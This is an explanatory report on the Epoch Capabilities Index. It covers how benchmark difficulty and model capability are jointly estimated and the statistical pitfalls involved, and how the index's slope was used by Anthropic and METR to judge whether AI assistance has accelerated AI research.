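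Even in the final version, four of the ten runs gave different agentic scores to 18 older or smaller models, though the results for frontier models were the same in all ten. The four skills are therefore a plausible description of current frontier models, but the data are too sparse to show that these are the right four.

Moving from one skill to four improved the predictions of left-out scores about nine times as much as adding the assumptions did. The human test-takers in the data probably account for part of the gain from the extra skills.

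### How much the growth rate changes

Ho and colleagues tested the growth rate by removing benchmarks at random, and theirs is still the best published test. Their 95% range was 0.43 to 0.64 raw units a year, or about 10 to 15 ECI points, around a main estimate of 13. If the September 2026 rate of 14 points a year varied in the same proportion, it would lie between about 11 and 16. This is only a rough guide, because the September 2026 estimate used more benchmarks and later models.

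Epoch's own revisions provide another check. In the December 2025 scores, the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro was 28.2 points, or 10.5 points a year. In the September 2026 scores, it was 26.9 points, or 10.0 a year. Epoch added benchmarks and results between those dates, and the rate changed by only 5%.

However, the anchor models limit how much any such revision can show. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. That choice provides no new evidence about pace, but it fixes the gain between their release dates at 17.7 points a year, whichever benchmarks are used. Changing the benchmarks can only change the rates before and after this period, relative to the rate within it.

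The choice of anchors also makes those other rates more sensitive to the mix of tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the five most Claude-like models in Epoch's component analysis, and GPT-5 was among the five least, so adding tests of office work and computer use would probably narrow the gap between them, while adding tests of images and advanced mathematics would widen it. If a new mix narrowed the gap from 0.84 to 0.76 raw units without changing the rest of the trend, a rate of 14 points a year would become 15.5.

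Nobody has published a test that removes a whole field, such as programming, from the index and re-estimates the yearly rate. The closest substitutes are the two narrower indices in Epoch AI's April 2026 report, one for mathematics and one for WeirdML. Only the mathematics index began to rise faster when reasoning models arrived. The ECI still rises steadily when its benchmarks are changed at random, but how fast it would rise with a very different mix of fields is unknown.

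## How benchmark difficulty is estimated, and where it can go wrong

The index seems circular because Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* defines model capability and benchmark difficulty in terms of each other, and nobody measures either one separately. A sceptic could object that models count as strong only because they pass hard tests, and that those tests count as hard only because weaker models fail them.

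### Why the circle is mostly harmless

Epoch's definition is not merely circular, because some sets of scores would not fit it. If 10 models each take 10 benchmarks, there are 100 scores, but the fit can adjust only 28 numbers: 10 capabilities, 10 difficulties and 10 slopes, minus the two that set the scale. Most possible tables of 100 scores would fit badly whatever values those numbers took.

For example, suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 73% on one benchmark. The log-odds of these scores are −1, 0 and 1, so the second model is halfway between the other two. A harder benchmark lowers all three scores and a steeper one spreads them out, but the equation keeps the second model halfway, in log-odds, on every benchmark. Scores of 5%, 12% and 27% on another benchmark would fit this pattern, but no choice of difficulty or slope could produce scores of 5%, 27% and 12%.

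Real scores contain some contradictions like this, but not enough to ruin the fit. The fit by Ho and colleagues predicted left-out scores to within about 10 percentage points, which an empty definition couldn't have done.

This defence depends on different benchmarks being tested on many of the same models. If a group of benchmarks shares few models with the others, there are few scores to check its estimated difficulties against, so the estimates could be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Consistency also doesn't show what the scale measures. If every benchmark mainly rewarded models for following instructions about the format of an answer, the fit could be excellent, but the scale would mainly measure skill at formatting.

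Difficulty therefore means how hard a benchmark is for the AI models in the data, not how much knowledge or ingenuity the tasks would require from a person. It also depends on the test conditions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model taking that test can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and has to submit its answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If Epoch raised the token limit and scores improved, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall, although the problems would be the same.

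### Benchmarks that no model can do yet

A new benchmark's difficulty is hardest to estimate when every model scores close to 0%. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high, because most scores on those benchmarks fall on the flat part of the curve.

A score of zero sets a rough lower limit on a benchmark's difficulty but no upper limit. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private problems. A model with an expected score of 7% would still get all of them wrong about 5% of the time, and one with an expected score of 2% would do so 44% of the time. If the slope is 0.2, these expected scores put the benchmark's difficulty 13 and 19 points above the model's capability. A difficulty 50 points above would make a score of zero even more likely.

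This is why errors tend to make the difficulty estimate too high. In the original fit, only the penalty on large numbers kept the estimate from rising without limit. The current fit prevents this by clipping scores, so that 0% counts as 0.1%.

A few correct answers don't help much in estimating a benchmark's difficulty. Suppose a model at ECI 150 solves one of the 41 problems and a model at 155 solves two. The curve through these scores gives an estimated difficulty of 176. If the second model solves one more problem, the estimate drops to 166.

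In Epoch AI's 2025 data for the original FrontierMath, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3% and GPT-5 25%. The table compares the curve through the first two scores with the curve through the last two.

| Scores used | Slope | Difficulty | Expected score for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.12 | 168 | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 | 0.22 | 155 | 25% |

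An estimate based on only the two early scores would have been about 13 points too high. It would also have been very uncertain, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1% is a rounded figure, and values between 0.5% and 1.5% would give difficulties from 157 to 184.

This kind of error raises the estimated yearly growth, because the first model to do well on the benchmark is rated too highly. On the early curve, GPT-5's score of 25% would imply an ECI of 159 instead of 150. The effect on the index is much smaller, because GPT-5's other scores also count and lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty. If FrontierMath had a tenth of the weight, GPT-5 would gain about 1 point. An extra point for the last of the 13 models on Epoch's line for reasoning models would raise the line's slope by about 0.2 points a year. The error also tends to shrink as more models reach the middle of the curve.

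### Weak links between eras

In the worked example with Easy, Middle and Hard, a small change in the one linking model's score shifted the estimates for every model beyond it. The same can happen between eras.

Suppose a model's score on a test gives its position relative to that test to within 2 points. If one model took both an old test and a new one, its two scores give the distance between the tests to within √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. With nine such models, the uncertainty falls to about 0.9 points if their errors are independent.

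But the models that connect two eras are often too good for the old tests and too weak for the new ones, so both of their scores come from flat parts of the curve, where scores are a poor guide to difficulty. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which both had an ECI of 126, scored above 90% on GSM8K but only 1% and 7%, respectively, on the mock AIME. On a curve with a slope of 0.22, which roughly fits the mock AIME, GPT-4's score gives the test a difficulty of 147 and GPT-4o mini's gives 138.

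If GPT-4 had been the only link, later models that had taken only tests as hard as the mock AIME would have been rated about 9 points too high. More linking models would help, and so would tests of intermediate difficulty. According to the rough curves for the two tests, a model scores between 10% and 90% on GSM8K if its ECI is between about 93 and 127, and on the mock AIME if its ECI is between about 128 and 148. No model is in the useful range of both tests, so other benchmarks have to link them.

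The estimated growth rate can end up too high or too low. If the models that link the old and new tests do unexpectedly well on the old ones, the fit overestimates their lead over older models. It then also places the new tests, and the newer models that took them, too high, which raises the estimated growth rate. If the linking models do unexpectedly well on the new tests, the estimate falls. The first case is probably more common, because old questions have had longer to leak into training data. Epoch AI warns of this for MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems from 2021, because developers have trained many models on similar material.

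A bad link shifts the scores of all later models by about the same amount, so it creates a false jump between the two eras without changing the rate within either. That jump could look like an acceleration in an analysis of breakpoints. A 5-point error somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, released just over three years apart, would change the average rate between them by about 1.5 points a year.

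Epoch fixes the gap between the two anchor models, so a bad link between them can't create a false jump there. An error that would otherwise exaggerate that gap lowers the measured rates of improvement before and after the gap.

Models from before 2023 have the weakest links to the rest of the data. When a reader asked about the missing years, Epoch AI replied that nothing technical prevented it from including older models. The index already contains old benchmarks such as GSM8K, but it lacks enough scores for the old models.

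When Ho and colleagues tried adding the early scores, the estimated growth rate fell, and the estimated speed-up in 2024 fell to about 1.7 times. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.0, although many people had found the first step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, or that the early estimates are unreliable.

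The second explanation would require a large but not implausible error. The two steps would be equal if GPT-3 were about 0.4 units, or 9 ECI points, weaker than estimated. Epoch's later 90% interval for Gopher, a 2021 model, was 28 points wide. If GPT-3's estimate is about 9 points too high, the estimated long-run growth rate is too low.

Two collections of tests from the same period can also be weakly linked. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, describes the company's internal version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few scores connect these benchmarks with Epoch's public data, so the notes warn against comparing Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch's.

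### Guessing and faulty questions

The S-curve runs from 0% to 100%, but guessing raises the bottom of the range on many tests and faulty questions lower the top. If g is the score from guessing and m is the highest score a perfect model could get, Epoch AI's correction for both amounts to

corrected score = (raw score − g)/(m − g)

Without the correction, guessing would shrink the measured differences between weak models. On a four-option test, two models with corrected scores of 10% and 30% have raw scores of 32.5% and 47.5%. The gap in log-odds is 1.35 with the corrected scores and 0.63 with the raw ones. A fit to the raw scores would therefore tend to place early models too close to stronger ones, which would lower the estimated growth rate.

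The correction assumes that a model with no relevant knowledge will score as well as random guessing, but some models score lower. Epoch AI found that three models got only 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing should get 25%. They often failed to give their answers in the required format, so they got no points even when they might have chosen the right option. The correction turns a raw score of 15% into −13%, which the fit has to treat as nearly zero.

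Formatting failures make some models look less knowledgeable than they are. If this affected early frontier models, it could raise the estimated growth rate. But the three affected models, including Yi-34B-Chat and an early release from the French company Mistral, were not on the frontier, so they can affect the estimate of frontier growth only indirectly, by making GPQA Diamond look slightly harder.

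Faulty questions are a bigger problem for the strongest models. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI had earlier done second reviews of a random sample and found errors in only about 1 problem in 20.

The difference between the two estimates matters a lot. Suppose two models have raw scores of 30% and 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2.

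| Share of faulty problems | Corrected scores | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% and 53% | 4 |
| 43% | 53% and 88% | 9 |

Underestimating the number of faulty problems hides differences between strong models and lowers the estimated growth rate, because scores stop rising as models approach the true maximum. The correction can also go too far, since a model can sometimes earn a point on a faulty problem, for instance by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer. If that happened, the true maximum for the old version was above 57%, and the correction exaggerates the gaps between models. Epoch limits this risk by preferring scores from the new version.

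The correction works only for errors that someone has found. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had reviewed eight more benchmarks. Epoch verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. Undiscovered errors probably make the index slightly underestimate recent growth, because they matter most when models are good enough to get nearly everything else right.

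### Precision near the top

Even a benchmark with no errors becomes less precise as models approach 100%. In a toy version of the index, built with Epoch's public code and an added noise term, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

These figures correspond to a slope of about 0.20 per point. On that curve, going from 20 to 21 correct answers out of 41 raises the implied ECI by half a point, while going from 39 to 40 raises it by 3.5 points. At a pace of 14 points a year, one lucky answer near a perfect score can therefore make a model look three months ahead of its rivals.

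The toy model probably exaggerates the contrast, because it assumes that scores scatter equally everywhere on the curve. If each of the 41 answers were an independent matter of chance, the uncertainty would be about 1.5 points at a score of 50%, twice the toy model's figure, and 3.5 points at 95%, almost the same as the toy model's. A benchmark would then lose a little over half of its precision between those two scores, rather than four-fifths.

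GPT-6 Astra's results show why a single test in this range isn't enough to estimate a model's ECI. Its 98% on Tier 4 implies an ECI of about 180 on the toy model's curve, but its actual ECI in October was 169. Mathematics is Astra's strongest field, and benchmarks on which it scored lower have more weight in its ECI.

Less precise scores also tend to raise the measured growth rate, because they increase the bias from picking the highest score. If the errors in the scores of four equally good models doubled from 2 points to 4 over two years, the growing bias would add about 1 point a year to the trend. Anthropic's score for Claude Mythos Preview was less precise because most of the benchmarks in the company's version of the index were too easy for the model.

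Some benchmarks still separate the best models of late 2026. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and Claude Fable 5.2 met that requirement in November. In software engineering, Lee found a 3-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra. The most useful benchmarks in that field are probably newer tests such as DeepSWE, FrontierCode and MirrorCode. EBR-bench, the board-game test of learning from experience, was well beyond the best models when Epoch AI launched it in July.

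A test that the best models fail doesn't necessarily show which is best. All six models fell short in Hong's trial on Epoch's own work, and the result could not have ranked them if they had all failed in the same way. A test can also stop being useful quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that, in six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty.

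### People as test-takers

Putting people on the same scale as AI models can give difficulty a meaning beyond "hard for AI." The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did this by collecting human scores from published studies and grouping them by level of expertise. It then fitted the human and AI scores together using Ho and colleagues' method, treating each group of people as if it were an AI model.

| Group | Scores used | Estimated capability (raw units) |
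|---|---|---|
| Average human | MMLU 35%, ScienceQA 88%, TriviaQA 80% | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | GPQA Diamond 22%, MATH Level 5 40%, OSWorld 72%, GSM8K 97% | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | GPQA Diamond 70% and 81%, MMLU 90% | 2.54 |
| Committee of domain experts | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 80% | 2.97 |
| Top performer | GeoBench 90%, MATH Level 5 90% | 4.53 |

In this fit, the skilled generalist is just below Claude 3 Opus, the domain expert is level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the committee is slightly above GPT-5, which scores 2.81. The lab predicted that AI models would reach the top performer's level by October 2027.

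The order looks sensible, but each position depends on only two to four scores. The top performer is a composite of two people, the best player on a photo-location test and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist's score was for the whole MATH benchmark, not just its hardest level. The committee's score on PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with each other. Its FrontierMath score combines the answers of several teams, 40 people in total, who had four and a half hours and internet access. These groups are too different for the distances between them on the scale to mean much.

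The lab also had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks to get this order. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert, because researchers had mostly given ordinary people tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. Average people scored 77% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, for example, and three volunteers got everything right on VPCT, a test of simple physics in images. The experts had mostly taken difficult science tests, on which they lost more marks.

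On Epoch's curve for ARC-AGI, the average human's score of 77% implies an ECI of 151, slightly above GPT-5's. But the average human scores only 35% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, or about 13% after correcting for guessing. No single capability level can explain both scores. The fit could accommodate AI models because roughly the same tests are hard for most of them, but different tests are hard for people.

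Missing data made the problem worse. When the lab filled gaps with its own estimates of how each group would have scored, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, though the average human was still too high on the scale. Removing the benchmarks that are hard for people but not for AI models, or the reverse, restores the expected order more fully. But that order is weak evidence that the scale works for people, because the lab chose the remaining benchmarks for their similar difficulty for people and AI models. The lab's later four-skill version keeps all the benchmarks and allows people to score higher than AI models on some skills and lower on others.

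A reader of the lab's post objected to the names of the groups. The reader argued that if AI had passed average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts, those people would no longer be employable, and they clearly still are. The reader concluded that the results show only that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. The lab says that a model at the level of a domain expert can't necessarily replace one, because benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and long projects. The objection is right about the labels, and a name such as "average score of PhD-level experts on science questions" would be clumsier but more accurate.

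Epoch's published index includes no human test-takers, so these problems don't change its estimate of yearly growth. But because of them, a gain of 14 points in a year doesn't correspond to any fixed step from one level of human expertise to the next.

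## Using the index's slope to detect faster AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If this speeds up research, better models will arrive sooner and could speed it up even more. Such a feedback loop should make a capability index rise faster, so the index's slope could serve as a warning sign.

Individual benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting faster AI research. Models may saturate several benchmarks within a few months because progress has sped up, but Ho and colleagues point out that this could also happen because the benchmarks were steep or similarly difficult. The index estimates each benchmark's slope and difficulty, so it can in principle distinguish these cases.

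### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect a speed-up. In a typical simulation, capability rises in a straight line from 2020, then at least twice as fast from the start of 2027. Benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the original rate. The simulation spreads 600 models over ten years and adds random noise to their capabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.05 raw units, or about 1.2 ECI points. Ho and colleagues score each model on a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks and discard scores below 5% or above 95%.

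They then analyzed the simulated scores as if they were real. They estimated the models' capabilities, selected the frontier models and fitted two joined lines, with the breakpoint estimated from the data. If the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor, such as 2, they counted this as a detection.

With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months if all models sped up. It detected four- and eightfold accelerations only slightly sooner. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only some did. That smaller share is 25% of models in the paper's main text but 10% in its appendix.

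Detecting a change in slope would probably take longer than two or three months with real data. The simulated models all fall within a point or two of the same trend, so many of them are close to the frontier. But in Epoch's September 2026 data, reasoning models set only 13 records in 21 months, or about two every three months, which is too few to estimate a new slope.

The simulations also assume a single, sudden change, whereas AI's contribution to research would more likely grow gradually. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year. If that rate suddenly doubles, the frontier will be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. If the rate instead rises steadily from 14 to 21 over a year, the same gap takes the full year to appear. Epoch AI has since fitted smoothly accelerating curves to real scores, but Ho and colleagues didn't test how soon their method would detect a gradual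 change.

### False alarms

The bigger problem is that the method often finds accelerations that aren't there. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period observed.

Short periods make false alarms likely. If each score has an error of 1.2 points, a slope calculated from two models released three months apart has an error of about 7 points a year. With models a year apart, the error falls to less than 2. A search for the best breakpoint can easily pick out a short run of releases that scored high by chance.

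The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how likely an acceleration was to begin with. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and the method always detects a doubling. An alarm would then raise that probability to only 23% if the false-alarm rate is 38%, or to 44% if the rate is 14%.

Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method, alongside other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They call their procedure "ad hoc" and suggest that established time-series methods could make it more reliable. Their simulations assumed normally distributed noise, but the errors in the real data were consistent with this in only one of four statistical tests. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, the simulated false-alarm rates could be too low.

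### Anthropic's version of the index

In April 2026, Anthropic began using a version of this test to assess its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Anthropic started from Epoch's code and combined Epoch's public scores with its own results. Most of the roughly 300 models came from Epoch's data set, but most of the benchmarks were internal. The two sets of scores are too weakly linked to compare AECI and ECI scores directly.

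Anthropic fits two lines to the scores of its own record-setting models, using each model's best setting, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It chooses the breakpoint itself, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate it as part of the fit. In April it tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The range is so wide because very few models come after each breakpoint, which makes the ratio sensitive to when the later line starts. Through Claude Opus 4.6, the AECI of Anthropic's best models had risen by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line. If the later line starts from a model exactly on the old trend six months before Mythos Preview, the old trend predicts a gain of 6.8 points, the actual gain is 12.6, and the ratio is 1.9. If it starts from a model on the old trend only two months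 before, the predicted gain is 2.3 points, the actual gain is 8.1, and the ratio is 3.6.

That score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated error bars by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. It also removed whole groups of benchmarks and models, and found that the ratio stayed relatively stable. To see whether every new model had initially looked like a break in the trend, it recalculated the index at each past release date using only the data available then. It still considered the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty.

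The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't continue the jump. Anthropic placed it only about 1 point above the old trend. It scored below Mythos Preview, so it didn't set a new record or change the slope ratio. At that point, the public models' scores were consistent with one unusually large step rather than a lasting change in pace.

### How Anthropic used the slope

The slope matters to Anthropic because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. In April, the policy set a threshold for automated research and development (R&D). A model would cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace.

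Anthropic had previously relied on automated research tasks, because a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up research much. Mythos Preview exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on these tasks, as its immediate predecessors had, so the tasks could no longer rule out a large speedup. Anthropic hoped to use the slope for this instead. It reasoned that if capabilities weren't improving faster, AI was probably not accelerating research, but if they were, the company would have to find out why.

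The slope had risen by nearly the required factor or more, but Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold. It gave four reasons for not attributing a doubling to AI:

- Staff involved in the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic kept the details secret.
- The slope reflects help from earlier models, so it can't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute.
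- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress.
- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own turned out to be exaggerated.

The third reason is that doubling researchers' output doesn't double the speed of progress, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take about a 40-fold increase in productivity, ten times the fourfold increase observed. If the speed of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power, that power is ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold increase in productivity would then speed up progress by only about 30%.

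Another productivity estimate, by Kwa (2026) of METR, uses Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. If progress scales with output to the power of 0.19, doubling output would speed up progress by only about 14%.

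Anthropic gave the most weight to its own experience with the model, which didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. One of 18 staff surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Even so, Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

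In May, METR (2026) criticised a similar argument in Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the report's conclusion lacked adequate support and that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The slope is useful here because it measures the combined effect of all causes, including many small contributions from AI that don't replace anyone's job.

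### METR's assessment in October 2026

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining its research, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free access to its models.

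METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The comparison period began around the 2024 break in Epoch's data, so METR was measuring a further speed-up from an already fast pace.

The main published evidence is the AECI. METR estimated that the AECI's slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier slope, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

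METR's ratio is higher than Anthropic's most recent public figure because METR included unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave a ratio of about 1.7. Adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. These models also make the one-step explanation for Mythos Preview less plausible, because capability kept rising quickly after it.

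In Epoch's public scores, Anthropic's pace rose from about 14 points a year to 23 after Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of 1.6. This is close to the 1.7 for released models, although Epoch's benchmarks are mostly different from Anthropic's.

But METR's ratio fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the ratio of 1.9 overstates its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case other developers' scores are inflated and the combined trend is misleading.

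Epoch's scores suggest a third explanation, that Anthropic was catching up. Opus 4.5 was about 3 points below the record when it came out in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 set a new record in June 2026. About a quarter of Anthropic's 12.5-point gain therefore closed a gap with its competitors. This matters for the warning sign because a company can catch up partly by adopting methods that others have developed.

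### What METR could and couldn't establish

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with a tentative estimate of 80%. It judged that other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's explanation in April that human researchers had made the advances behind Mythos Preview. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

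The slope alone couldn't have supported these conclusions about causes. METR also relied on interviews, internal studies of how much AI sped up work, and data on how Anthropic used its computing power. Much of this evidence remains secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that, to avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

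Outsiders can therefore examine the argument based on the AECI but not the stronger case that METR may have. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended partly on data the company supplied. Much of METR's evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, where AI systems tend to do best.

The two organisations also differed over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI hadn't yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private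 report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

METR's central numbers don't quite settle this. If progress is now 2 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI then multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, short of a doubling. If progress is 3 times as fast, the same calculation gives 2.1. Under a strict reading of the April policy, the answer depends on differences much smaller than METR's uncertainty. A company that waits until it can establish a factor of 2 will probably respond too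 late, which is a good reason to treat 1.7 as a warning too.

The factor of 1.7 also conflicts with Anthropic's April calculation. If the pace of progress scales with researchers' productivity to the power of 0.19, researchers would have to be about 15 times as productive to speed up progress that much. Staff reported a fourfold increase for Mythos Preview. Either AI's effect on productivity grew enormously in half a year, progress responds to productivity more strongly than Anthropic assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

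### What a slope says about causes

Ho and colleagues attributed about 7 of the 13 points the frontier gains each year to better algorithms and data, and about 6 to extra compute. The table starts from that split and adds four invented scenarios. It sums the contributions, although AI help would probably multiply the effect of human work.

| Scenario | Extra compute | Human research | AI assistance | Points a year |
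|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 6 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Compute grows faster | 12 | 7 | 0 | 19 |
| Researchers find a better method | 6 | 13 | 0 | 19 |
| AI speeds up research | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| AI makes up for slower growth elsewhere | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |

The second, third and fourth scenarios produce the same slope, so separating them requires information from outside the index. Compute is probably the easiest to check. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, doubling its contribution would mean increasing training compute about 20-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, which would be obvious in a company's records. Determining who deserves credit for a new method is much harder, especially if a person had the idea and an AI system wrote the code and ran the experiments.

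Something like the third scenario has probably happened before. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and they attribute the error to the arrival of reasoning models. An alarm based on the slope could have gone off then, even though AI systems could do little research on their own.

The last scenario is a problem for Anthropic's use of the slope to rule out AI-driven acceleration. In it, AI contributes 5 points a year, but the total hasn't changed because compute is growing more slowly and researchers are finding fewer improvements. The steady slope correctly shows that overall progress hasn't sped up, but not that AI contributes little or that the pace would stay the same if the company bought more computing power.

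A steady slope is also weak evidence about the newest models. Developers need months to turn research into a finished model, so even an accurate slope mostly reflects how much earlier systems helped researchers. METR dates the change in Anthropic's slope to October 2025. Anthropic first reported a bend six months later, and METR published its estimate after 13 months. More frequent internal tests could shorten this delay, but companies would also need to track compute, staff numbers and the work done by AI to tell what caused the change.
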